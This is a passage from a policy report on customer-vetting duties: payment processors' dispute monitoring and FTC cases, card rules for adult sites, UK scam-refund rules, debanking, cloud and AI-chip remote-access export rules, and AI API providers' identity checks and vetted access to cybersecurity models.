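The networks also count disputes. Until it introduced a new programme in April 2025, Visa monitored merchants with at least 100 disputes in a month and a dispute rate above about 1%. Mastercard fines merchants whose rate stays above 1.5% for two months in a row. The merchant's bank pays the fines and passes them on to the merchant.

The requirement for 100 disputes spared small shops from scrutiny over two or three complaints, but it also let dishonest merchants avoid monitoring by splitting their sales among several accounts, which the industry calls load balancing. A hypothetical merchant with 5,000 sales and 200 disputes a month has a dispute rate of 4%. If it splits its sales evenly among four accounts, each has only 50 disputes, too few to trigger monitoring. To get several accounts, the merchant needs a processor that is careless or willing.

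### Processors that hid the merchant

The FTC has brought cases against such processors for more than twenty years. Paddle, a UK-based company, agreed in June 2025 to pay $5 million. According to the FTC (2025), Paddle opened merchant accounts by presenting itself as the seller, or "merchant of record", and then ran payments through them for many unrelated companies, including tech-support schemes that frightened people with fake virus alerts. The banks that opened the accounts had checked Paddle, not the companies using it. The same knowledge gap arises when a phone carrier signs calls for a reseller, but the FTC alleged that Paddle used the gap to help schemes evade detection.

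One of those schemes was Reimage, and Nuvei processed its payments too. The FTC sued Nuvei in September 2026 and settled at the same time. Subscription Insider's *Nuvei to Pay $4.85M to Settle FTC Claims Over Merchant Screening* (2026) reports that Nuvei neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The complaint quotes internal messages that show how a company with good written rules can come to ignore them.

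Nuvei's policy required KYC checks and barred merchants with hidden owners and sellers of anti-virus software who used inaccurate advertisements. In 2017, Reimage applied for an account, listing a paid director from Cyprus as its owner and an Isle of Man address that belonged to a company-formation service. The FTC alleges that Nuvei knew the real managers were in Israel and the call centres were in India and the Philippines. Nuvei's chief operating officer wanted the account open quickly and wrote that "KYC can follow later on".

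Reimage's dispute rate exceeded 1% in 57 of the 60 months from January 2018 to December 2022. Nuvei spread the sales across several accounts, and its head of risk management wrote that "we will manage, will split their traffic with more banks". In early 2020 Microsoft made a test purchase, documented the scam and sent its report to Visa. Some of Nuvei's staff wanted to close the account. Visa fined Nuvei €25,000, which Nuvei deducted from Reimage's takings. Nuvei kept processing Reimage's payments until mid-2023, when Reimage learned that the FTC was investigating and shut down. Nuvei processed more than $9.5 million of Reimage's sales after Microsoft's report, so the fine was roughly 0.3% of that amount.

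Many buyers who complained had seen the name of a Nuvei subsidiary on their card statements, because the subsidiary had presented itself to other processors as the merchant. When they asked it for a refund, it told them that it was only a payment provider and that they should talk to Reimage. Companies in the phone industry have given similar replies.

Nuvei's $4.85 million payment is less than a sixth of the more than $30 million that it handled for Reimage between 2017 and 2023. But only about 53,000 of the roughly 399,000 sales in the complaint, or 13%, involved US cardholders. If those sales were of average size, they came to a little over $4 million, so the payment would cover the American losses and leave little as a deterrent. The FTC will use it to compensate consumers, and the order bans Nuvei from load balancing and from serving tech-support sellers that use telemarketing or pop-up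 warnings.

A few days later Humboldt Merchant Services, which processes payments for gambling and adult businesses, settled for $12 million without admitting wrongdoing. According to Payments Dive, a trade publication, the FTC alleged that Humboldt used over a thousand sham accounts from 2021 to 2023 to process roughly $100 million in payments. Humboldt said this happened under former leadership.

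The sums were once larger. In 2020, First Data and a former executive paid $40.2 million after allegedly ignoring repeated warnings from employees and banks, according to the FTC. The FTC could obtain no money in its 2022 case against Electronic Payment Systems, which had opened accounts for fictitious companies, because of a Supreme Court ruling the year before (FTC, 2022). The agency can still seek refunds when a company breaks a specific rule, such as the telemarketing rule it invoked against both Paddle and Nuvei. Courts can also punish a processor that breaks an earlier order. In one such case, a court imposed $6.5 million but refused to ban the executives from the industry, the National Law Review reported.

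All this liability is fault-based. In the Nuvei case, the FTC formally took the position for the first time that it must prove a processor knew, should have known or avoided knowing about a merchant's wrongdoing. Ferguson and Meador (2026) argue in *Joint Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson and Commissioner Mark R. Meador* that some bad merchants get past even the best checks, and that if processors were liable for all of them, they would serve only long-established businesses and shut out small and new ones. But the FTC will treat a processor as knowing whatever the networks' required checks would have uncovered, so a processor can't avoid liability by failing to check.

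The argument is sound up to a point, but the card system already imposes strict liability for disputed charges, and new shops still get accounts. That liability is small enough for a merchant's bank to price. The bank can estimate the risk of refunding a lamp, and it can usually get the money back from the shop. It couldn't price open-ended liability for everything a merchant does. A limited duty to refund, regardless of fault, can be combined with larger penalties for those who knew.

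### The card rule that reaches content

Most payment rules cover only the kind of business a merchant runs, but Mastercard's rule for adult websites also covers each picture or video. It followed a December 2020 New York Times column that described videos of rape and of children on Pornhub. Mastercard and Visa blocked their cards on the site within days, and Pornhub removed millions of videos from unverified uploaders.

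In April 2021 Mastercard announced requirements for every site that sells adult content, effective that October. A site must:

- document the age and identity of everyone who uploads material and everyone who appears in it, and have the consent of those who appear;
- review material before publishing it;
- resolve complaints about illegal or non-consensual material within seven business days;
- let anyone depicted ask for removal.

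The site checks the videos, and the merchant's bank must certify to Mastercard that the site has effective controls. Mastercard doesn't look at the videos itself. This is a chain of vouching in which each company relies on the one below, like the chain behind a call from a reseller's customer. It has more force than the phone version because the card networks can fine the merchant's bank over prohibited adult content, cut off the merchant and have it put on MATCH.

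In response to the rule, large platforms demanded identity documents and consent forms from performers' co-stars as well as from the account holder. In August 2021 OnlyFans, a subscription site where many sex workers earn their living, announced that it would ban sexually explicit material from October. After its creators protested, it reversed the decision within a week. Its chief executive blamed banks rather than Mastercard, so the episode shows the pressure on adult sites in general and can't be attributed to this rule alone.

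No one seems to have independently counted how much illegal material the rule has kept off the internet. A count would be hard to produce because abusers can move to sites that don't take cards. Pornhub's catalogue shrank before the rule was introduced, so the drop isn't evidence that the rule works, but it does show how quickly a site will act when it is about to lose card payments.

Performers and the adult industry's trade group, the Free Speech Coalition, objected that the requirements cost lawful workers income and made them hand identity documents to many websites, any of which could leak them. In 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union asked the FTC to investigate the policy as an unfair business practice. It argued that a dominant private company was restricting speech that no legislature had banned.

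The objection about power is harder to answer. Laws already prohibit child abuse images and non-consensual pornography, and a company that processes payments for a site has good reason not to profit from either, so it can reasonably require age and consent checks. But a performer whom a site wrongly turns away has no court to appeal to, and often no other card network would treat her differently. Payment companies have since put pressure on sites that host AI models too. A content rule like this needs a narrow target, such as consent, that a site can document without judging whether the material is tasteful.

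### How the UK makes banks repay scam victims

Chargebacks protect people who pay by card, but people who pay by bank transfer have traditionally had little protection, since they gave the instruction themselves. In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a fraudster tricks the victim into sending money, perhaps by posing as her bank or by advertising goods that don't exist. Some UK firms used to refund victims under a voluntary code. On 7 October 2024 the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) replaced the code with a mandatory rule that made the firms at both ends of the payment share the cost of refunds, as Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) explains.

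If a buyer in Leeds sends £900 by bank transfer to a lamp shop that doesn't exist, her bank normally refunds her within five business days, though it may take up to 35 if it needs to investigate. It may deduct an excess of up to £100. It then recovers half of the refund from the firm that held the fraudster's account. If it deducts the full £100, each firm pays £400.

The rule covers individuals, small businesses and charities with an income below £1 million, on the UK's two main transfer systems (PSR's *One year on*). There are several exceptions:

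- Firms need not refund more than £85,000 per claim.
- International transfers, cards, cash and cheques fall outside the rule, as do claims made more than 13 months after the last payment.
- A firm can refuse a customer who was grossly careless, unless she was vulnerable in a way that affected her ability to protect herself.
- A customer who invents a scam gets nothing. The industry calls this first-party fraud.
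- An ordinary dispute with a real seller doesn't count. A buyer who paid Harrow Lamps by transfer and received a plastic lamp would probably fall under this exception, while a buyer who paid by card could dispute the charge.

In the 18 months to March 2026, firms repaid £316 million, according to the PSR (2026). Customers made about 438,300 claims, of which 301,500 were within the rule. Published repayment rates differ widely because they measure different things.

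| Share repaid | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 65%, up from 54% before the rule | The value of all confirmed scam losses, including many the rule doesn't cover |
| 88% | The value of claims the rule covers, including any part above the £85,000 cap or within the £100 excess |
| 97% | Claims within the rule, as the PSR gives it; probably a share of claims, since firms refused 3% for carelessness |

For a victim, 88% is the relevant figure if her payment was an ordinary UK transfer, and her chances are probably worse if it went abroad.

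Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned, compared April to December 2023 with October 2024 to June 2025, using data from 20 firms. The value of comparable scams fell by 21%, or £73 million a year, and losses fell from £181 to £116 per £1 million sent. Payment firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention, claims handling and compliance, while their total refunds hardly changed. Subtracting the extra spending from the fall in losses gives the net benefit the PSR reported, £17 million to £29 million a year.

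It is unclear how much of the fall the rule caused. Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP scam performance data released by PSR* gives losses of £145 million for the first half of 2024, before the rule began, which was already 18% below the same period a year earlier. Frontier treated most of 2024 as a transition, reasoning that firms were already preparing for the rule. Some were, and one told the reviewers that the rule was the "main driver" of its investment. Frontier also found that firms with the highest fraud rates improved the most, as one would expect if the new liability worked, but firms with unusually bad figures tend to move back towards the average anyway.

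Some fraud may also have moved to international transfers, which the rule doesn't cover. Losses on those transfers have risen by £39 million a year since 2023. If the rule had caused all of that increase, the remaining benefit of £34 million would be less than the extra spending. That assumption is pessimistic, since these losses might have grown anyway. Frontier's calculation may also understate the benefit because it puts no monetary value on distress, and 85% of victims in the PSR's survey reported long-term effects. The rule probably reduced fraud, but its net benefit in pounds is uncertain.

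The receiving firm's half of the refund is the part of the rule most relevant to vouching. Before the rule, the firm that had opened the fraudster's account generally refunded nothing, even if it had signed the voluntary code. Plenitude reports that, among firms receiving scam payments, the rate of fraud by value at those outside the PSR's main reporting group was 41 times that of the 14 largest banking groups. US phone carriers show a similar but smaller split between careful and careless companies. Careless UK firms now have to pay when fraudsters use accounts they opened, and Frontier found that firms had strengthened their monitoring of incoming payments, mainly to find accounts used to pass on stolen money.

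Critics had predicted that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless. The PSR sees no sign of this, because firms refuse so few claims for carelessness. This is weak evidence, since refusal rates depend partly on how strict firms choose to be. One firm rejected more than a quarter of its cases for carelessness, while others rejected none. Firms also differ in the share of claims they class as coming from vulnerable customers (from 2% to 38%) and in whether they deduct the excess from refunds. The PSR plans to consult on making treatment more consistent.

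The regulator's managing director, David Geale, also wants technology and phone companies to do more. They pay none of the cost of these refunds, even when a scam begins with a fake advertisement or a spoofed call.

### Lawful customers who lose their accounts

Making banks pay for their customers' wrongdoing gives them a reason to accept or keep fewer customers who look risky, including some who are honest. When banks drop a whole category of customer, the industry calls it de-risking, and "debanking" has become the political term. UK payment firms raised this worry with Frontier, which found no increase in firms leaving the market and no fall in new entrants. Frontier had only a year of data and didn't measure how many individuals had lost accounts.

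US evidence on the checking duties is less reassuring. In a 2018 study, the Government Accountability Office estimated that about 80% of banks along the Mexican border limited or refused accounts to customers they considered high-risk for money laundering, because those customers attracted more scrutiny from regulators. A cash-heavy business near the border may be lawful, but the bank earns a few hundred dollars a year from the account and could face a heavy penalty over it, so refusing is the easy choice. Suspicion reports are also confidential, so a bank that closes an account after filing one can't tell the customer about it, and she can't correct a mistake in it.

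Politicians of both parties have complained about this at different times. From 2013 the Justice Department ran Operation Choke Point, which investigated banks and processors serving merchants it thought were prone to fraud. Payday lenders and gun dealers said they had lost accounts as a result, and the department ended the operation in 2017. Ferguson and Meador cite an FTC statement about that period when they explain why they will sue a processor only if it knew of the wrongdoing.

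The Trump administration has gone further. In 2025 the OCC and the Federal Reserve stopped examining banks for "reputation risk", the danger that a customer might embarrass the bank. That August the president ordered regulators to remove the concept from their guidance and to look for banks that had turned customers away over their politics, religion or lawful business. The OCC reported in December that the nine largest national banks had restricted some lawful industries between 2020 and 2023, including firearms, coal, tobacco and adult entertainment. These measures target refusals based on taste or politics. They do less for the shopkeeper near the border, because banks can still cite money-laundering risk, as they usually do.

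In 2026 policy also moved in the opposite direction for one group. Executive Order 14406 told the Treasury to strengthen customer checks, partly because of risks that it linked to unlawful immigration. On 17 November FinCEN proposed changes to the rule on company owners, which the law firm WilmerHale sets out in WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). There are three:

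- Banks would no longer have to ask a company for its owners again each time it opens another account. FinCEN had already granted this relief, and the proposal would make it permanent.
- Banks could ask owners about immigration status and permission to work where other risk factors justify it.
- Banks could not accept an individual taxpayer identification number from an owner in place of a Social Security number.

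Few people will miss the repeated questions. The FDIC, which insures bank deposits, welcomed the proposal because it would let banks concentrate on the greatest threats (FDIC, 2026). But the change on taxpayer numbers could shut out honest people. The tax service issues these numbers to people who owe US tax but can't get a Social Security number, so an owner who has one is at least known to the government. If Harrow Lamps belonged to such a person, she might need another document that her bank would accept, or a different bank.

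None of the three changes would help a bank find out whether the named owner owns the company. WilmerHale advises banks to "proceed judiciously" with questions about immigration, because Congress, the states or a later administration may ask them to justify each question. FinCEN is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

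## Know-your-customer proposals for cloud computing

Cloud companies that offer what US rules call infrastructure as a service (IaaS) rent out processing power, storage and network connections over the internet, and customers can run almost any software on them. One customer might host a shop's website while another trains an AI model or launches a cyberattack on a hospital. Since January 2021 the US government has wanted to require these companies to identify their foreign customers, much as banks identify account holders, but it has never finished the rule. It has instead imposed narrower customer checks through export controls on AI chips, most recently in November 2026.

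### From the 2021 order to the 2024 proposal

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021. According to the order, foreign hackers rent US servers, then move to new ones and destroy the evidence before investigators can get records through legal process. Foreign resellers make this easier, because the US company knows only the reseller. The order directed the Commerce Department to propose, within 180 days, rules requiring US providers to verify the identity of foreign customers.

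The department asked for the public's views that September but didn't publish its proposal until 29 January 2024, about two and a half years late. By then, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, Executive Order 14110, had also directed it to require reports when foreigners rent US computing power to train powerful AI models, and to make foreign resellers check customers' identities. The department covered both orders in one proposal, which has the same title as part of the 2021 order, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*.

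### What the proposal would require

The proposal covers any US company that sells IaaS, including US resellers and companies that offer only a free trial. Each would need a written customer identification programme. Suppose Harrow Lamps rents a small server for its website. The provider would first have to decide whether the customer was American. If so, the identity checks would stop there. If the shop were in Canada, the provider would have to collect:

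- the customer's name and address;
- how it pays, and from what source;
- its email address and telephone number;
- the internet addresses from which it uses or manages the account;
- for a company, where it is registered, where it mainly does business and who its owners are.

The provider would then verify the customer's identity, using documents or other evidence, and would need a procedure for cases where it couldn't. It would keep the records for two years after the account closed and certify its programme to the department every year. Much of this follows the bank rules, but the provider would also have to record the internet addresses its customers use, which banks don't ordinarily have to do. This suits the order's purpose, because an address log can help investigators even if the name on the account is false.

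A US provider could sell through a foreign reseller only if the reseller had its own written identification programme. The provider would have to keep a copy, give it to the department within ten days of a request, and end the relationship within 30 days if the reseller didn't fix its failings. The provider could still hold a copy without knowing whether the reseller follows the programme. The FCC's proposed upstream checks go further, since a phone carrier would have to investigate the upstream company itself and watch its traffic.

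A provider could apply for an exemption if it ran a programme to detect and deter abuse, for example by watching for warning signs in how people use their accounts and acting on them. The exemption reflects the idea that a company may learn more from watching an account than from looking at a passport. TD Bank's failure supports this view, because many of the warning signs were in the deposits.

The Secretary of Commerce could also ban or restrict accounts from a particular country or customer that was heavily involved in attacks. Cloud companies would not have to examine their customers' files, and a hacker with valid identity documents could pass the checks.

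### Reports on foreign AI training

Besides verifying customers' identities, a provider would have to tell the department within 15 days of learning that a foreign customer had arranged to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Foreign resellers would report to the US provider, which would pass the report on to the department. Each report would include who the customer was, how much computing the training would take, when it would start and end, and how the customer protected the model from theft.

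The proposal left the exact definition of such a model to later notices. The 2023 order had set a provisional threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations over the whole training run. An Nvidia H200, a widely used AI chip, can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, 10,000 of them would need almost four months to reach the threshold, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. A provider would almost certainly notice a rental of that size because it bills the customer for it.

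A cloud provider would have more trouble telling what its chips were doing than checking who was renting them. A customer that rents 10,000 chips may be training one model, training several small ones or answering users' questions with a finished model. The provider can get clues from the traffic between machines, but for a firm answer it would have to ask the customer or look inside the customer's work. Its report to the government would therefore be weaker than its identity check, although the report would provide information about large foreign projects that the government might not otherwise have.

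### The objections

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, objected that the rule would be easy to evade, cost providers money and drive away foreign customers.

A hacker can evade the checks by signing up with a stolen identity, breaking into someone else's server or renting from a company outside the US that the rule doesn't bind. The best reply is that the 2021 order was mainly about lost evidence, and records can be useful even if they don't stop anybody from signing up. Such records identified Kramer after the fake Biden calls, but he had used his own name, which a competent foreign intelligence service would not do. The checks would probably help most against careless criminals.

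Providers already hold most customers' email addresses and payment details, so the new expense would come from verifying identities, finding companies' owners and tracking resellers. It would fall hardest on small hosting firms that rent out servers for a few dollars a month, just as the cost of customer checks falls hardest on small banks. The department tried to ease this burden by letting each provider fit its programme to its own risks. The exemption would help small firms less, because the companies most likely to qualify are the large clouds that already have security teams.

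The loss of foreign customers is the most serious of the three objections. A law-abiding engineering firm in Munich might not want its owners' names in a file that the US government can request, and it can rent a server from a German company instead. Bank customers gain less by moving their accounts abroad because most countries have agreed to similar customer checks through the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body. No equivalent agreement covers cloud companies. Until other countries adopt similar checks, a US rule could send some honest customers to foreign providers along with the dishonest ones.

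The proposals would also reduce privacy for domestic customers. Only foreign customers would have to prove who they were, but providers would have to screen everyone to find them. People who rent servers anonymously for good reasons, such as dissidents who publish from abroad, would have to identify themselves.

The department never formally replied to these objections. US agencies normally answer comments when they publish a final rule, and there was no sign of one by mid-2026. Trump revoked the 2023 AI order on 20 January 2025, which removed the instruction behind the training reports and the reseller checks. Trump's own 2021 order remains in force, so the department could still finish the identity rules. Because the proposal never took effect, there is no evidence on how often cloud customers would pass its checks with false documents.

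### Why renting a chip was not exporting it

The US has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since 2022, but until recently a Chinese company could rent the same chips in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a January 2009 opinion on cloud computing by the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The bureau concluded that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export rules, and it confirmed this view in 2014. A chip installed in Malaysia therefore counted as an export to Malaysia, even if a Chinese company was using it remotely.

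In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. The two 2026 rules were narrower and attached conditions about remote users to the chips.

### The January 2026 rule: vetting remote users in China

Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. It made it easier to sell the H200, chips of similar power and weaker ones to buyers in China and Macau. Previously the bureau presumed that it would refuse a licence. Now it considers each application on its merits if the exporter certifies several things, some of which concern people who would use the chips over a network:

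- The exporter must get a description of the buyer's know-your-customer procedures and send it to the bureau.
- It must list the intended remote users that are in China, Russia, Iran or five other named places, or whose ultimate parent company is based there.
- It must confirm that no military or military-intelligence user, and no company on certain US blacklists, will get remote access.
- If the buyer is itself a cloud company, the exporter must verify that it won't give those parties access to algorithms trained on the chips, or pass on the weights of models trained on them to anyone not named in the application unless the bureau agrees.

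A Chinese data centre would therefore vouch for its customers to the exporter, and the exporter would vouch for the data centre to the US government. The data centre knows its customers best. But it wants the chips, and the exporter wants the sale. Lingo relied on a similar promise from Life, its robocall customer, though here the exporter would at least have to produce a list of names that somebody could check.

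The rule requires independent testing of the chips, but not of whether the buyer follows its customer procedures. An independent US laboratory with no financial stake in the deal must test a sample of each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims, and the bureau can disqualify a laboratory at any time. The bureau promises routine checks on relevant parts of the certifications, by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, which leaves open how often it will look at a data centre's customer list.

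The bureau's paperwork estimate also suggests modest expectations. The bureau forecast 100 more licence applications a year, requiring 28.3 extra hours of work in total, or about 17 minutes each. That presumably covers only filling in the form, because vetting a cloud company's customers would take longer.

### The November 2026 rule: data centres that serve Chinese companies

The rule that came closest to closing the rental gap took effect on 19 November 2026. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security took the unusual step of announcing that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) Because the rule is interim final, it binds companies immediately while the bureau takes comments, which are due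 by 19 January 2027.

Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) centres on section 744.24 of the export regulations. Anyone who ships advanced AI chips to a data centre in any country needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that it will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Russia. A company also counts if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these places. The document also tells chip exporters and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including their indirect owners. The bureau will consider each licence application on its merits.

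US export rules define knowledge broadly. It includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company consciously ignores facts or avoids learning them. Suppose a company formed six months ago in Kuala Lumpur orders 2,000 chips, and the only customer it has ever announced is an AI laboratory in Shenzhen. An exporter that fills the order without asking who will use the chips would struggle to deny knowledge. An exporter that asks sensible questions and receives a convincing lie has a much better defence. The FTC took a similar position on knowledge in the Nuvei case, where it treated a payment processor as knowing what the required checks would have shown.

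The rule measures computing power in total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. An H200 has a TPP of about 990 times 16, or 15,800. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12,000,000, or about 760 H200s. A cluster that size would need more than four years at full speed to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the rule covers much smaller customers than the AI reports proposed in 2024 would have.

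The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones that share work as one. If a Singapore company with a parent in Shenzhen rents 500 H200s at one site and 300 at another, neither site exceeds the limit alone, but if the sites are linked, their total is about 12.6 million and the operator needs a licence. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the limit and on how linked sites are added together.

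An exporter can judge only what it knows at the time of sale, but a data centre can take on a Chinese customer a year later. The rule treats this change of customer as a new transfer of the chips, even if they never leave the building. The owner or operator must then get the licence, even if the operator had no part in the original export.

Data centres that were already providing computing power above the limit to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Under the rule, those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". For a data centre that needs new chips every few years, losing its supplier could hurt more than a fine, much as removal from the FCC's database cuts a carrier off from other carriers. Morrison Foerster notes that the bureau makes contestable claims about whether some earlier arrangements were lawful.

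The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted. Companies with a US parent don't need a licence if the government receives the required reports.

The November rule doesn't replace the 2024 proposal, because it governs chips sent abroad. A data centre in Virginia that rents domestic chips to a Chinese company appears to fall outside it. The 2024 proposal would have covered that data centre, along with a foreign hacker who needed only one cheap server.

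### What a cloud company vouches for

| Measure | Who makes the statement | Who relies on it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposal | The US cloud provider, and foreign resellers through it | The Commerce Department and investigators | Who the foreign customer is; for large AI training, also what it is doing |
| January 2026 rule | The data centre in China, then the exporter | The bureau | Who will use the chips remotely, and that barred users won't |
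| November 2026 rule | The data centre, to its chip supplier and in any licence application | The supplier and the bureau | Where customers and their parent companies are based, and how much computing they get |

In each case the cloud company vouches to the government or to a supplier, not to the public. A person who receives a fraudulent email sent from a rented server never sees the provider's customer record, and wouldn't gain a right to compensation if it were false. Fines under export law go to the Treasury and can reach twice the value of the transaction, so they could be large for a shipment of AI chips.

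The rules focus on identity partly because a cloud company can check it without opening its customers' files. Those files can include medical records, source code and private messages, and many customers encrypt them. Identity also matters most under export law. The same training run on the same chips may be lawful for a company in Ohio but need a licence for one in Shenzhen, so a provider could inspect all of the customer's code and still not know whether to allow the run.

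The rules are hardest to apply where they depend on how the chips are used. The November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick products or videos for users, because the bureau doesn't see the same security threat in them. The owner of a Chinese video app could rent chips for recommendations and then use some of them to train a language model. The operator may be able to detect the change from the pattern of work, but it will often have to rely on what the customer says. The January condition on passing on model weights is even harder to enforce, because customers can copy the weight files.

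### The Megaspeed investigation

The closest thing to an enforcement case involves Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents Chinese companies computing power from chips in Southeast Asian data centres. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China in breach of export controls.

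The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. US agents and the Singapore police also inspected Megaspeed's sites, after which the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation. In November 2026 the two departments promised to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". Singapore has confirmed that it is also investigating possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed.

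If the suspicions of diversion are right, a rule on renting would have caught only part of the problem, because the chips themselves went where they shouldn't have. Still, the case shows how much time can pass between a first suspicion and a restriction. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have waited to avoid a quarrel with China. A careful supplier that is willing to lose the sale can act faster than a government with a trade truce to protect.

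### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered a more direct solution. The *Remote Access Security Act* (Congressional Record, 2026) would add remote access to the main US export-control law, so that the Commerce Department could regulate renting a controlled item as well as selling it. Bill Huizenga, a Republican supporter, told the House, "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either."

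The bill would give the department clear authority over remote access but wouldn't itself require customer checks. The department would have to keep two congressional committees informed before using this authority but wouldn't need their approval. Officials would no longer need to treat a new customer as a transfer of chips, and they could apply controls to data centres inside the US. The bill's definition of remote access includes access that happens through recklessness or negligence, a lower bar than the "knowledge" in the November rule, although the bill states that it doesn't lower the standard of proof for crimes. A cloud company that honestly failed to notice that a customer had a Chinese parent company might be liable if its check was careless.

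That could make providers more diligent, but it could also lead them to turn away small foreign customers whose ownership is hard to establish, as some US banks have done near the Mexican border. The effect would depend largely on what the department counted as reasonable care, which the bill leaves to later regulations. The bill limits the power to uses that the Secretary finds could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

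The House committee approved the bill 51 to 0, and the full House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which had already received a companion bill from Senator David McCormick in December 2025 (wtfvote.us, *Remote Access Security Act*). In mid-November 2026, the Associated Press still reported only that the House had passed it. If the Senate doesn't act before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

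## What AI API providers check and promise

API providers can see every request their customers send, but no general US law requires them to find out who those customers are. The large providers have written their own rules instead. Their checks mostly deal with identity, and they require the most from customers who want the most dangerous abilities. Since August 2026, California and the European Union have required AI companies to mark what their models produce so that people can tell where it came from.

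### What a new customer has to show

Opening an ordinary account requires little proof of identity. In 2025, Google let anybody with a Google account in a supported country create a free key for its Gemini models, and linking a billing account raised the limits. Mistral, a much smaller French provider, asked its free users for a phone number. A payment card adds some assurance, because the issuing bank has presumably checked the holder. The AI company then relies on the bank's checks, and a stolen card will work until its owner notices.

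Some customers have to show more. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes two checks that the company may require before a customer can use certain models or features:

- In a business check, the customer gives its legal name, address, registration or tax number and intended use. OpenAI may compare these with official records and screen the customer for risk.
- In an identity check, a person photographs a physical government ID and may have to take a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation.

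The limit of one organisation per person is useful because somebody who wants a hundred verified accounts needs a hundred people's identity documents. A buyer can still pay strangers for the use of their documents, as fraudsters do to hide a company's owner from its bank.

A customer that fails the checks keeps its existing access, so only newer or more sensitive features depend on passing. OpenAI won't explain individual decisions, and its staff can't override them. Failing is less serious than losing a bank account, but an honest developer could be shut out of a new model without learning why.

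Anthropic also asks for an ID and selfie, plus a registration number if the customer is a business. A contractor, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* limits the checks to "a few use cases", and OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* describes its requests as occasional. Neither company appears to publish the share of accounts it has verified, but these descriptions suggest that most customers have never shown an ID.

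Providers also refuse customers by country. Anthropic went further in September 2025 and barred companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places it doesn't serve, such as China. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says companies from those places had kept using its services through subsidiaries elsewhere. The Financial Times had pointed to a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

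TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reported that the ban could cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Few phone carriers have given up that much business by choice. But Anthropic didn't explain in its announcement how it will find out who owns a customer. Banks struggle to do this, and an AI company with no legal duty to ask is unlikely to do better, except where the owner is well known.

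### Vetted access to cybersecurity models

The strictest checks apply to models that can help people break into computer systems. Security staff need these models to find weaknesses in their own systems, but criminals want to find those weaknesses too. In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant that refuses less often when a vetted user asks for help with defensive work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

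The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. Blue is for everyday defensive work, such as analysing malware, and individuals aged 18 or over can apply. Their eligibility depends on verifying their identity and on account security, including hardware security keys, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*. Red is for more advanced testing and is open only to approved organisations. Using the most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval, and requests must come from an internet address on an agreed list.

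OpenAI reviews each application for access based on identity, risk, intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity in general. Paying more doesn't guarantee approval. After approval, an administrator must still turn on access for particular users or projects. Customers may use it only internally. They can't resell it, build it into their own product or pass on requests for somebody else. A company that wants to serve outside users must go through a separate partner programme.

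OpenAI's ban on resale deals with a problem phone carriers have, which is that they can vet a reseller without knowing the reseller's customers. The ban still depends on customers obeying it, though OpenAI can watch for traffic that looks like many strangers sharing one account.

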